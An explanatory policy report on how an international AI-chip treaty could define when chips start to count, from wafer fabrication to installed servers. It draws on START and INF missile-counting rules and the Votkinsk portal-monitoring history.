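# When an AI chip begins to count under a treaty, from wafer to installed server

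## What must be decided, and how an AI chip is made

AI chips are processors specialised for training and running artificial intelligence models, and the largest models need thousands of them working together in data centres. Few companies can make such chips, so researchers who want enforceable international limits on AI have often focused on the hardware. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches how states could keep verified accounts of AI chips, each with a unique identifier and a declared location, as a test of feasibility rather than a policy proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. No treaty on AI chips is in force.

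A treaty that counts AI chips must define an entry point and a unit of account. The entry point is the event that makes a new chip accountable, meaning that its owner or state must answer for it under the treaty's limits and reporting duties. The unit of account is the object that counts as one item. Drafters can choose the two separately. For example, they could count individual chips but make them accountable only when a data centre switches on the server that holds them.

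The total depends heavily on which unit the treaty counts. The GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized server from the American chip designer NVIDIA, holds 72 AI processors, each built around two large pieces of silicon. Ten of these servers count as 10 items if the unit is the server, 720 if it is the processor and 1,440 if it is the piece of silicon.

The entry point determines which existing chips go uncounted. The research group Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that NVIDIA held about 700,000 finished but unsold H200 chips at the end of 2025. A treaty that began counting at installation would have missed all of them. Counting from packaging would have included them, but not the silicon still waiting to be packaged. Counting from the raw wafer would include that silicon too, but it would also count future scrap, because a good part of the silicon on a wafer never works.

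Arms control negotiators have faced this problem before. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which barred each side from deploying more than 6,000 nuclear warheads on a total of 1,600 missiles and bombers. Factories could keep producing weapons under the treaty, so the negotiators had to decide when a new one began to count. They set a moment for each kind of weapon, and a missile counted when it first left a production facility. Each side declared the number, type and location of its weapons, and the other side checked the declarations by satellite and inspection. Baker found no serious accusation of non-compliance with START, and in 2001 the US State Department announced that the final ceilings had been met. That record makes START the natural model for an AI chip rule. Its approach is harder to apply to chips, though, because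 a chip passes through several factories, often in different countries, and leaves each one as a different object.

### From wafer to installed server

| Stage | Object at the end of it | Can it compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | Finished wafer carrying many dies | Only on test equipment |
| Wafer test and cutting | Separate good dies | Only on test equipment |
| Packaging with memory | Packaged module, not yet proven | Probably, but nobody has checked |
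| Final test | Packaged module ready for use | Yes, once a board supplies power and data |
| Mounting on a board | Board with one or more modules | Yes, inside a host computer |
| Server assembly | Complete server or rack | Yes, given power and cooling |
| Shipment | Server or loose parts in transit | Not while unpowered |
| Installation | Installed server | Yes |

**Wafer fabrication.** A fabrication plant, or fab, starts with a wafer, a round slice of very pure silicon usually 300 millimetres across. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a repeated cycle in which machines deposit a layer of material, project a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. The wafer stays whole throughout and ends up carrying a grid of identical rectangles of circuitry, called dies. Epoch AI estimates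 that one wafer yields dozens of usable AI dies.

NVIDIA designs most of the world's AI chips but owns none of the factories (fabs) that make them. It buys wafers from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Analysts often estimate that TSMC has roughly 90 percent of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity. Epoch AI treats that figure as uncertain by about five percentage points either way for the newest processes.

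The number of plants depends on what one counts. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, report that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Scher and colleagues count only the plants that support the TSMC process family used for most AI chips, and suggest there are probably two or three. They also note that China has its own emerging supply chain, so a treaty built around TSMC's customers would not cover all AI chips.

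The number of fabs is also rising. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's first Arizona fab is increasing production, that a second will begin receiving equipment in the last quarter of 2026, and that a third will follow in September 2027.

A fab that makes AI chips mostly makes other things. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon) took only about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced wafer capacity in 2025. Apple alone probably used more of the newest wafers than all four together. An inspector at the fab would therefore have to find the AI wafers among a much larger number made for phones and computers.

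**Wafer test and cutting.** Testers touch fine probes to each die to check whether it works, and a saw or laser separates the dies. According to Epoch AI, between 50 and 85 percent of dies typically pass at advanced processes. Larger dies fail more often, and AI dies are among the largest made. Sources differ on the order of the two steps. Epoch AI puts the test before the cut, while IAPS describes cutting first and testing afterwards. A treaty clause that refers to a "tested die" would have to specify which test.

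Where a wafer is cut also matters, because it determines what crosses a border. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* reported in July 2026 that TSMC's Arizona fab was producing wafers in volume for Blackwell, NVIDIA's current generation of data-centre chips, and that all of them travelled some 7,000 miles to Taiwan for cutting and packaging. These wafers leave the United States uncut, and nobody can run an AI model on an uncut wafer. Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages* explains that even a separated die can't be used in a computer until it has gone through assembly and test.

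**Packaging with memory.** An AI processor needs memory that can feed it data very quickly. Most designs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies wired together vertically. HBM comes from a separate set of companies. SK Hynix and Samsung make it in South Korea, and Micron makes it in Taiwan and Japan, so the memory has usually crossed a border before it is packaged with the processor.

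A packaging plant combines the processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into a module. The dominant technique is TSMC's Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, or CoWoS, in which machines place the dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin base full of fine wiring, then fix that base to a sturdier one. A Blackwell module contains two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, so any ledger that began by counting dies has to record that two of them are now part of one module. It must also record packaging failures, because the dies and memory in a failed module are lost. Epoch AI puts the success rate at 95 to 99 percent for the mature version of CoWoS and somewhat lower for the version that Blackwell uses.

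CoWoS packaging looks like the most convenient point in the chain for a treaty to start counting chips. In 2025, four designers took a tenth of TSMC's advanced wafers but about 87 percent of its CoWoS capacity and some 90 percent of the world's HBM by value. Most of the chips that pass through a CoWoS line are AI chips. Tom's Hardware reported that, as of July 2026, all of TSMC's CoWoS lines were in Taiwan.

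But that concentration is loosening fairly fast. Epoch AI puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. TrendForce (2026), relaying a Taiwanese press report, gives 120,000 to 140,000 for 2026, with another 50,000 to 60,000 at outside packaging firms. The work is also spreading to more sites within Taiwan. TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (2025) describes a new plant in Chiayi whose Phase 2 was due to start production in 2026, ahead of Phase 1, due to reach mass production in 2027.

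Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) reports an agreement between TSMC and the American packaging company Amkor, whose first Arizona factory should begin production in early 2028. TSMC plans its own packaging lines in Arizona before 2029, and Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than three million of its AI chips in 2028. A rule that depends on watching a few factory gates in Taiwan would therefore need rewriting within about two years.

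**Final test.** The module goes through functional tests and then "burn-in", in which technicians run it at extreme temperatures and voltages to expose weak parts. A module that passes is, for the first time, a working AI processor that needs only a board and a power supply. Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for wafer test and cutting, and about eight more for packaging, assembly and final test. A finished wafer therefore takes roughly two to three months to become finished chips, and at any moment a large quantity of silicon is between those two stages.

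**Boards and servers.** Contract manufacturers mount the modules on circuit boards, which supply power and connections, and build the boards into servers. NVIDIA lists Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble and test its final products. Its supply chain is still mainly in Asia, but Foxconn is building a factory in Houston to make server trays, and Wistron will assemble and test complete systems in Fort Worth. Both will use modules packaged in Taiwan.

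More companies are involved in server assembly than in the stage before it. Virtually every major server maker offers NVIDIA's platforms, and no short list of factories covers them all. Servers also vary more than the products of any earlier stage. One common type holds eight modules and the NVL72 holds 72, so "one server" is a poor measure of computing power unless the treaty also records what is inside.

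**Shipment and installation.** A server, or a crate of loose boards, travels to a customer, perhaps through a distributor or a warehouse. Technicians at the data centre mount the hardware, power it and connect it to the network, and it becomes an installed server. There are far more possible destinations than factories. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, only a small fraction of which are likely to house AI chips. These numbers are a large part of their case for following chips forward from the fab instead of searching for data centres afterwards.

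### Tracing, counting and controlling use

Negotiators can easily misunderstand each other about when a chip should "come under" a treaty, because the phrase covers three different duties. Tracing an item means keeping a record of its identity and location. Counting it means adding it to a total that the treaty limits. Controlling its use means restricting or checking what it computes.

Each duty requires something different of the object. Tracing requires only that it can carry a serial number, so a wafer can be traced even before anyone knows how many of its dies work. Counting against a limit requires a definite quantity, which cannot be known before the wafer is tested. Controlling use requires a working machine.

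Existing proposals already separate the duties. Scher and Thiergart treat locating chips as one policy goal and verifying that nobody is using them for a large training run as another, each with its own methods. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring starts at fabrication, and checks on use take place in declared data centres. The governing council may also limit annual chip production, but such a limit would need its own definition of when a chip has been produced.

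The entry point is the moment when counting begins, though a treaty may also require records of things that do not yet count. Suppose a treaty traces wafers from the fab, counts modules once they pass final test, and checks use from the day a server is switched on. A fab finishes a wafer in March and logs it. In June the modules made from it pass their tests and count against the responsible state's cap. Inspectors start checking how the chips are used in September, when the data centre powers up the racks. Starting all three duties in March would have used part of the state's cap on dies that later failed, while starting them all in September would have left the chips without any required record for the six months when they were easiest to divert.

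## When a missile began to count under START

Article III, paragraph 6 of START sets out when each kind of newly built weapon began to count. The table below paraphrases these rules from the US State Department's *START Treaty* and adds what the other side could look for at each step.

| New item | Entry point | What the other side could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missile | It first leaves a production facility | A missile, or a container big enough for one, passing the factory gate |
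| Mobile launcher (a road vehicle or railcar that carries and fires a missile) | It first leaves a production facility for mobile launchers | A very large vehicle outside the plant |
| Silo launcher | Builders have finished both the excavation and the concrete, or 12 months have passed since digging began, whichever is earlier | A deep hole and a building site, open to the sky for months |
| Submarine-launched missile | It first leaves a production facility | The same as for a land-based missile |
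| Launch tube on a submarine | The shipyard first launches the submarine | A hull in the water |
| Heavy bomber | The airframe first comes out of the building where workers assemble or convert it | An aircraft standing outdoors |

Each of these events takes place outdoors or at a factory's edge. The two countries watched each other largely by satellite, and satellites can't see work inside an assembly hall. The official American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, describes accountability for bombers as "tied in all cases to the appearance of the completed airframe", so a half-built bomber did not count.

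Missiles were harder to monitor than bombers or submarines because a missile could leave a plant in a closed container and disappear into the road or rail network. START therefore allowed inspectors to permanently monitor plants that made missiles for mobile launchers, as American inspectors did at Votkinsk in Russia. Missiles meant for silos were less of a problem because silos were easy to find.

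The word "first" in these rules matters because a missile might go back to the factory for repair. Without that word, its owner could have argued that the missile stopped counting while it was there. Under the rules as written, a missile became accountable once and stayed accountable until its owner destroyed it, used it up or removed it from the count by another agreed procedure.

### Why the silo rule had a clock

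Most of the entry points are events on a particular day, but building a silo takes months, and the builder controls the pace. If a silo had counted only on completion, a country could have dug a hundred silos, poured most of the concrete and stopped. None would have counted, even though they could all have been ready soon after work resumed.

The treaty doesn't explain the 12-month limit, but the most likely reason is to close that loophole. The limit also spared the two sides from arguing about whether a particular silo was finished. They agreed that excavation begins when ground is first broken, which a satellite has a fair chance of dating. The silo counted within a year of that date, whether or not the concrete was finished.

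The drawback was that an unusable hole could count as a launcher. If bad weather or a budget cut held up a project, it would still use up part of the owner's allowance after a year. This drawback seems acceptable, since the owner chose when to start digging.

Counting early caused another difficulty, because a silo or submarine could become accountable before anyone had flight-tested the missile it was meant to hold, and START had no way to assign warheads to an untested type. The American commentary concluded that the owner would have to declare an existing type of missile in the launcher and convert it on paper later, unless the two sides agreed on something else. A chip treaty that counted silicon early could face the same problem if nobody yet knew which product the silicon would go into.

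START exempted prototypes from its main limits, though it still restricted where they could be kept. A missile of a new type remained a "prototype" while it had made no more than 20 test flights, had no deployed launchers and had no warheads assigned to it. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that this let each side alter or cancel a design before it counted towards those limits. Chip designers also make early samples, and a drafter would have to decide how many to exempt.

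### What counted as one missile

A rule that counts a missile once it leaves the factory works only if both sides agree on what a missile is. The Americans stored and moved their missiles in separate stages, the rocket sections that burn one after another in flight. The Soviets kept most of their land-based missiles fully assembled inside launch canisters, tubes used for storage, transport and firing.

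Paragraph 3 of Article III of START set what counted as one missile according to how the missile was kept. The treaty's annex of definitions, the US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, defined "production facility" to match those units.

| How the owner kept the missile | What counted as one missile | Work that made a plant a production facility | Types covered in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
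| In stages | The first stage | Assembling first stages | All American types and the Soviet SS-13 |
| Assembled, without a canister | The assembled missile | Joining two or more stages | Soviet submarine missiles |
| Assembled, in a canister | The missile in its canister | Joining all the stages and loading the missile into its canister | Other Soviet land-based missiles |

An American first stage counted as a whole missile once it left its factory, even though it could not have reached a target on its own. The upper stages did not count as missiles. Every missile has exactly one first stage, so counting first stages gave the number of missiles that could be assembled. Separate rules covered where the rocket motors for some of those first stages could be kept before the stages counted as missiles.

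The same method would need adjusting for AI chips, since a Blackwell module has two processor dies. A treaty would have to count dies throughout or state how many dies each type of module contains.

The canister rule dealt with a different problem. Nobody could see inside a canister, so START treated every one as containing a missile from the time it first left a plant where workers had installed a missile in it. The presumption lasted until the owner fired the missile or took it out for elimination. Inspectors did not have to open each canister to count it, and an owner could not lower the count by claiming that a canister was empty.

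There were exceptions for canisters on museum display and for those holding training models. The second exception left a gap, because a satellite can't tell a canister with a training model from one with a real missile, and training models could be kept at undeclared sites. According to the American commentary, a sighting of a canister at such a site would probably go to the treaty's joint commission, where the owner might offer a special visit to settle the matter.

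The definition of a production facility also limited how far up the supply chain the treaty reached. It did not cover a factory that made only second stages, or one that made only the truck for a mobile launcher, because the production facility for mobile launchers was where workers mounted the launching mechanism on the vehicle. For bombers, it was the plant that assembled the complete airframe.

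Some types of site, such as repair and storage facilities, fell under the treaty's definitions only if their owner had listed them. Within those bounds, a country had to declare any plant that met the definition of a production facility. An entry rule based on factory exit needs this requirement, because a country could otherwise avoid the rule by leaving a factory off its list. A chip treaty that started counting chips when they left a "packaging plant" would similarly need to define such plants by the work done there, particularly while new ones are opening.

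For long-range nuclear cruise missiles, an important class of weapon, START counted each bomber equipped to carry them as a fixed number of warheads, rather than counting the missiles as they left the factory. The number was ten for each of the first 150 such American bombers, although some B-52s could carry 20 missiles. It was eight for each of the first 180 such Soviet bombers, which the treaty allowed to carry up to 16.

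The rule saved both sides from tracking thousands of small weapons, but it made the count less accurate. According to the American commentary, it could leave up to 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet warheads uncounted. Negotiators could accept that because the two gaps were nearly equal. A chip treaty that assigned a fixed number of chips to every server would make a similar trade-off, but the errors might not be equal on both sides.

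### Becoming accountable and becoming deployed

A missile became subject to START when it left its factory, but it did not yet count towards the limit of 1,600, which applied only to deployed weapons. A deployed missile and its launcher together counted as one.

A new road-mobile missile, such as the Soviet SS-25, became accountable as a non-deployed missile when it left the plant in its canister. It then counted toward its side's limit of 250 non-deployed mobile missiles. Unless it was in transit, it could be kept only at certain kinds of site, such as storage or repair facilities. If a crew later loaded it onto a launcher at a loading facility, the missile and launcher together added one to the deployed total when the launcher drove out.

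For silos and submarines, START measured deployed missiles by counting launchers, because the launcher was the part the other side could see. A silo counted as holding a deployed missile as soon as the silo itself became accountable, even if it was empty. A submarine with 24 launch tubes added 24 to the deployed total on the day it entered the water, whether or not it carried any missiles.

This created a risk of counting some missiles twice. If a crew took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, the empty silo still counted as loaded, and the missile might also have counted as a spare. The treaty avoided this by treating the missile as still in the silo as long as it stayed at that base and no other missile replaced it.

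START limited spare missiles less strictly than deployed ones. For example, it set no overall ceiling on spare submarine missiles and mainly restricted where they could be kept. The negotiators evidently cared most about weapons that were ready to fire, but still wanted to know about the rest.

A chip treaty could use the same structure. Chips in a warehouse could be accountable, with a declared location and perhaps a separate cap, and chips in installed servers could face a stricter limit. The main danger would be a large stock of finished chips that a country could install quickly.

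### New START and what has followed it

START expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START (the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*), was signed in April 2010 and kept most of START's rules for when an item began to count. Missiles and mobile launchers still began to count when they first left a production facility, and submarine launch tubes when the submarine was launched.

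Under New START, a silo instead became accountable "when the silo door is first installed and closed". This is simpler to state and observe than the completion of concrete work. But because there was no time limit, a country could keep a silo out of the count by leaving off its door. The negotiators may have thought this acceptable because a silo with no door is visibly unfinished, though their reasons are not in the text.

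New START also dealt more directly with weapons in reserve. It capped deployed missiles and bombers at 700, warheads at 1,550, and launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, at 800. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, another official American commentary, explains that the last limit was meant to stop either side from building up a reserve and then rapidly exceeding the deployed limits. Spare missiles remained outside all three totals, though each side still had to declare them.

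The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. It expired in February 2026, and no agreement has replaced it. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Even if that deal held, it would have ended in August.

President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the main limits, and as of December the United States was not negotiating with either Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they gave no time frame and announced no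 arms control talks. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to speak of starting a formal dialogue, with Washington alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

New START reached the end of its permitted term and the governments did not agree on a successor, so the START entry rules are now a precedent rather than current law. The treaty's expiry is not evidence that the rules for counting new missiles had failed, but it does show that a well-drafted entry rule isn't enough to keep a treaty in force.

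### What carries over to chips

START's negotiators chose a different event to start the count for each kind of weapon. The other side had some means of observing each event, and each was hard to undo. A country would not return a submarine to the slipway just to lower its count. A missile can easily go back into the factory, but the treaty counted it from when it "first" left, so returning it had no legal effect on the count.

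The steps in making and installing a chip tend not to be both hard to reverse and easy to see. Cutting a wafer and packaging a module are very hard to reverse, but they happen indoors, among machines that also do other work. A data centre is much easier to see from above, but technicians can remove a server and send it elsewhere. A chip treaty would probably have to rely more on inspectors and records than START did, and use legal wording to compensate where a step can be physically reversed.

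The comparison is weak in three other respects. One is the number of items. In September 1990 the United States had 2,246 accountable missiles and bombers and the Soviet Union had 2,500. NVIDIA's reported stock of unsold H200 chips at the end of 2025 was about 150 times the two combined. An error of 1 percent in counting that stock would leave about 7,000 chips unaccounted for. But one missing chip matters far less than one missing missile, because training a large model takes thousands of chips. A chip treaty could tolerate small errors that would have been alarming under START, as long as they did not accumulate.

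Missiles and chips also differ in size. START classed a missile as "heavy" if it weighed more than 106 tonnes at launch, and its inspection rules used the phrase "large enough to contain" for containers and vehicles that might hide an accountable item. Applied to packaged modules, which can fit in hand luggage, that test would exclude almost nothing. Inspectors watching a factory gate for chips would have to check small parcels as well as trucks.

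The last difference between missiles and chips is ownership. Under START, the country that owned a weapon was always responsible for it. Private contractors built many American missiles, but the government was the only customer and remained responsible for the finished weapons. New START barred both countries from basing accountable weapons abroad and from transferring them to third parties, except under existing arrangements with other states. AI chips are commercial goods that cross several borders, so a chip treaty would have to specify which state is responsible for a chip when it begins to count.

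## Checking what leaves the factory gate

If a missile begins to count when it first leaves the factory, the other side needs a way to know that it has left. Satellites were a poor way to watch closed railcars, so the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside each other's plants. This is called portal monitoring, after the one exit, or portal, through which large cargo may pass. It began in 1988 under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, and continued under START.

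*INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from a history of the INF inspections, explains that each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant on the other's territory, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could watch the exits and patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. On July 2, 1988, the first 24 Americans went to the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed Soviet city of 100,000 people, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah.

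### A permitted missile that could hide a banned one

The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20, a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and went on assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages, travelled in canisters of similar size and weight, and left the plant in similar railcars. If an SS-20 had left inside an SS-25 canister, an inspector measuring the outside would not have known.

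Inside the canister, the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so inspectors had to detect a difference of 20 centimetres in the middle of a closed tube. The negotiators gave the Americans the right to X-ray the second stage in every canister declared to hold a missile. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also pick a canister and have its end opened to look at the missile itself.

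Opening eight canisters could deter cheating but not rule it out. Suppose 40 missiles left the factory in a year and five of them were really SS-20s. Inspectors who opened eight canisters at random would have had about a 69 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. The X-ray mattered so much to the Americans because it covered every missile.

Magna did not have this problem, because the United States made no permitted missile that resembled a banned one. The negotiators chose it for reciprocity. The plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, a banned American missile, from 1982 to 1987. Under the treaty, monitoring would stop at both sites if, after the second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling any missile that looked like a banned one. Both countries would regain the right to monitor if assembly resumed.

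### How the gate worked

The two governments settled the detailed procedure in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which they signed in December 1989, almost 18 months after the inspectors arrived.

| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | American | Soviet |
| Ways out of the plant | One portal, with a rail line and a road | One road portal and two other exits |
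| Vehicles large enough to need a closer look | Railcars, or trucks with a cargo section, at least 14 metres long | Vehicles that could carry cargo at least 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter |
| Check on a declared missile or stage | Measure the canister, X-ray the second stage, open eight canisters a year | Look at and measure every stage above the size limit |

At Votkinsk the procedure ran as follows.

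1. At least 30 minutes before a large vehicle reached the portal, the plant told the inspectors when it would arrive and whether it held a missile at least as big and heavy as an SS-20.
2. The vehicle drove out at no more than ten kilometres an hour, past infrared sensors that measured it. The inspectors controlled the traffic lights and barriers.
3. If the vehicle was under the 14-metre limit, they let it go.
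4. If it was over the limit but the plant had declared no missile, they looked inside.
5. If the plant had declared a missile, they looked inside the railcar, measured the canister and took the X-ray image. They could also use one of their eight openings.
6. An inspector and a Soviet escort signed the data recorded for the monthly report.

The size limit kept the work manageable because most of the 400 to 500 vehicles that entered and left Magna in an average week were too small to carry a large rocket stage. Inspectors did not have to measure passenger cars. Once they had measured one vehicle of each type, trucks carrying nitroglycerin and similar cargoes drove through without stopping.

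The rules also protected Soviet secrets. The X-ray image could cover only the second stage of the SS-25, plus 25 centimetres on the side where the imaging began and 7 centimetres on the other. The Soviets could shield the rest of the missile, and they placed radiation detectors on the railcar to check where the beam had fallen. If the image showed too much, the inspectors had to erase it and start again.

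If the X-ray machine broke down and the inspectors couldn't repair it within four hours, the missile could leave without an image. But if the Soviets had caused the fault, or the cause was outside anyone's control, the missile had to wait.

### The CargoScan dispute

The X-ray machine, a commercial system called CargoScan, was the last piece of equipment to come into use. By June 1989 the inspectors had working cameras, sensors and barriers, but CargoScan still needed buildings, safety tests and Soviet approval of both the machine and how the Americans would operate it.

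In February 1990 the Americans declared the X-ray system ready. Soviet officials disagreed, raising questions about the magnetic tapes that would store the images, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also worried that the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and reveal details of its design. In Washington, opponents were using the delay as evidence that nobody could verify the treaty.

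On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the gate. The inspectors measured it by hand, and the American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked for a scan, but the Soviets refused to move the railcar to the scanner. Both sides agreed to put it in a heated inspection building nearby, where they watched it together while their governments talked. The Soviet Defence Ministry had told the plant that it would be fined for late deliveries, and Soviet staff put the bill at $27,000, according to The Moscow Times.

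On the evening of March 9, plant officials announced that the railcar was leaving. Peterson declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty rights, ordered photographs and had the canister opened. The inspectors shone torches inside and saw three stages, which suggested an SS-25. Two more railcars with missiles left the same day, and the inspectors measured those by hand. All three missiles left without being X-rayed, and the Americans looked inside only the first canister.

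The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Both governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days reviewing the procedures with the on-site staff. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could do under the December memorandum. By the end of March, the Americans were scanning missiles leaving the plant. The US government classed the episode as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

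The 1987 treaty gave inspectors the right to use X-rays, but the two sides had not yet agreed on the machine, the image or the operating rules. Scanning became routine only some 20 months after the inspectors arrived at Votkinsk, and missiles kept leaving the plant in the meantime. The dispute stayed small because the inspectors had other checks and both governments wanted to settle it.

Treaty drafters should therefore agree on the equipment before the duty to use it begins. An annex could list each instrument, what it may record, who keeps the data and how long a shipment must wait if the instrument fails. It should also name a fallback check. Chips should count when they leave the factory, even if the equipment isn't working.

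### What START changed, and why the inspectors left

START's negotiators seem to have learned from this. The U.S. State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment for the Perimeter and Portal*, an annex to START's inspection rules, lists the equipment down to the traffic lights and measuring poles and explains how inspectors may use it. Both sides had to agree to anything else.

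Inspectors at the gate also had an easier task under START than under the INF Treaty, which required them to find out which missile was in the canister. Under START, the SS-25 was itself an accountable weapon, and a canister leaving the plant counted as a missile. The US State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring* required a written declaration of the number and type of missiles 30 minutes before they reached the portal. The inspectors, now called monitors, read the identifier on each canister, measured the outside and let it go. According to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, monitors could not X-ray the missiles. The treaty did let the host choose imaging to prove that an undeclared container held no missile.

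INF monitoring ended at both Votkinsk and Magna on May 31, 2001, when the 13-year monitoring period ran out. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk for another eight years because they had also been monitoring it under START since January 1995. Russia had no equivalent post in the United States during that time. Its right to monitor a missile plant at Promontory, Utah, had lapsed in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making the missile concerned.

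Monitoring at Votkinsk ended when START expired on December 5, 2009. An agreement reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009) required the monitors to stop work and leave Russia by that date. The Washington Times (2009) reported that the Obama administration had decided not to seek a new agreement to keep them there. Congressional officials said the administration had told them it "got stuck" with a deal made under President Bush. Paula DeSutter, who had been responsible for verification under Bush, replied that there had been only a proposal. She said it left out Votkinsk because the Bush team did not intend to limit missiles and so did not need to count every new one.

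New START limited missiles and still counted them from the time they left the factory, but it did not bring back the permanent monitors. A treaty can therefore start counting items when they leave the factory without keeping inspectors at the gate, but it then depends more on declarations, visits and intelligence. These could include tracking missile test flights, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told The Washington Times, but AI chips have no test flights.

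### A gate at a chip plant

At Votkinsk, inspectors could ignore any vehicle too short to hold an SS-20 missile. A length limit would not work for packaged chip modules, because even the cars that inspectors at Magna did not have to measure could carry many of them.

If each module takes up half a litre in its protective tray, a van with ten cubic metres of cargo space can hold 20,000. In estimating the cost of inspections, Baker assumes that a serious violation would need between 10,000 and 100,000 chips running for a year. One van could carry enough for a violation at the lower end of that range, so inspectors would have to look inside every vehicle. Theft by individual workers is less worrying because it would take thousands of trips.

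Whole wafers are easier to check. A fab that shipped only uncut wafers could have a size limit of about 30 centimetres, the width of a wafer. The limit would be useless if anyone cut wafers on the site, and it would not distinguish AI wafers from the more numerous wafers made for other chips.

To tell AI chips from other chips, inspectors would need a feature like the 20-centimetre difference that distinguished the SS-25 missile from the SS-20. The pattern on the wafer would work, but it is the chip design, which the customer wants to keep secret. Inspectors would have a better chance at the packaging plant, because most modules on an advanced packaging line are for AI and the stacks of memory beside the processor are fairly distinctive. A coarse X-ray image might be enough to count modules in a sealed box without revealing their circuitry, although someone would have to test this and chip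 companies would have to accept it.

With so many shipments, opening even a small share can reveal a lot. Suppose a plant ships 100,000 boxes declared to contain ordinary chips, but 1,000 of them contain AI modules. Inspectors who opened 230 boxes at random would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. If they opened only eight, as at Votkinsk, the chance would be about 8 percent. A chip treaty should therefore set the number of openings as a share of shipments or as a target chance of detection. Sampling the declared boxes cannot find chips that leave the plant some other way.

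A manufacturer's yield, the share of its dies that work, is a trade secret that affects its costs and is valuable to competitors. An inspector could calculate it from the number of wafers that went in and the number of good dies that came out. But if inspectors see only the good dies, the plant could report working dies as scrap and send them elsewhere.

A chip treaty could follow the X-ray rules at Votkinsk, where the two sides agreed in advance on the small part of the missile that inspectors needed to see, and the Soviets could check that the inspectors saw nothing else. At a chip plant, the detailed production records could stay on site under joint control, and inspectors could take away only the totals that the treaty requires. This would limit the leak of confidential information but not prevent it, because inspectors would still see the records they check.

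### Checks inside the plant

Baker sketches a more thorough approach that states could use to verify their accounts of AI chips. It covers three ways of producing chips in secret.

| How a state might hide production | Checks in Baker's sketch |
|---|---|
| Declare the machines but under-report what they make | Instruments on the machines or their power systems; a search for undeclared purchases of materials; gate monitoring for undeclared chips |
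| Run undeclared machines inside a declared fab | Inspections to look for machines; checks of the plant's layout for secret rooms; monitoring of purchases; gate monitoring for chips going out and machines coming in |
| Build a secret fab | Satellites and other remote surveillance; monitoring of suppliers' sales; inspections of suspicious sites |

The most direct threat to an entry rule is under-reporting, in which a state declares a factory and its machines but does not report some of the output. An instrument on a machine could count the wafers that pass through it, which would catch extra production before it reached the gate. The instrument would still need a way to tell AI wafers from others. It might log a code for the pattern that the machine is printing, without recording the pattern itself.

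Checks on materials have a similar weakness in a mixed fab. Suppose AI chips account for 10 percent of a fab's wafers, and inspectors can match its purchases to its declared output to within 2 percent. That margin of error equals a fifth of the AI wafers. The check is likely to be more precise at a packaging plant, because each Blackwell module needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which few other products use.

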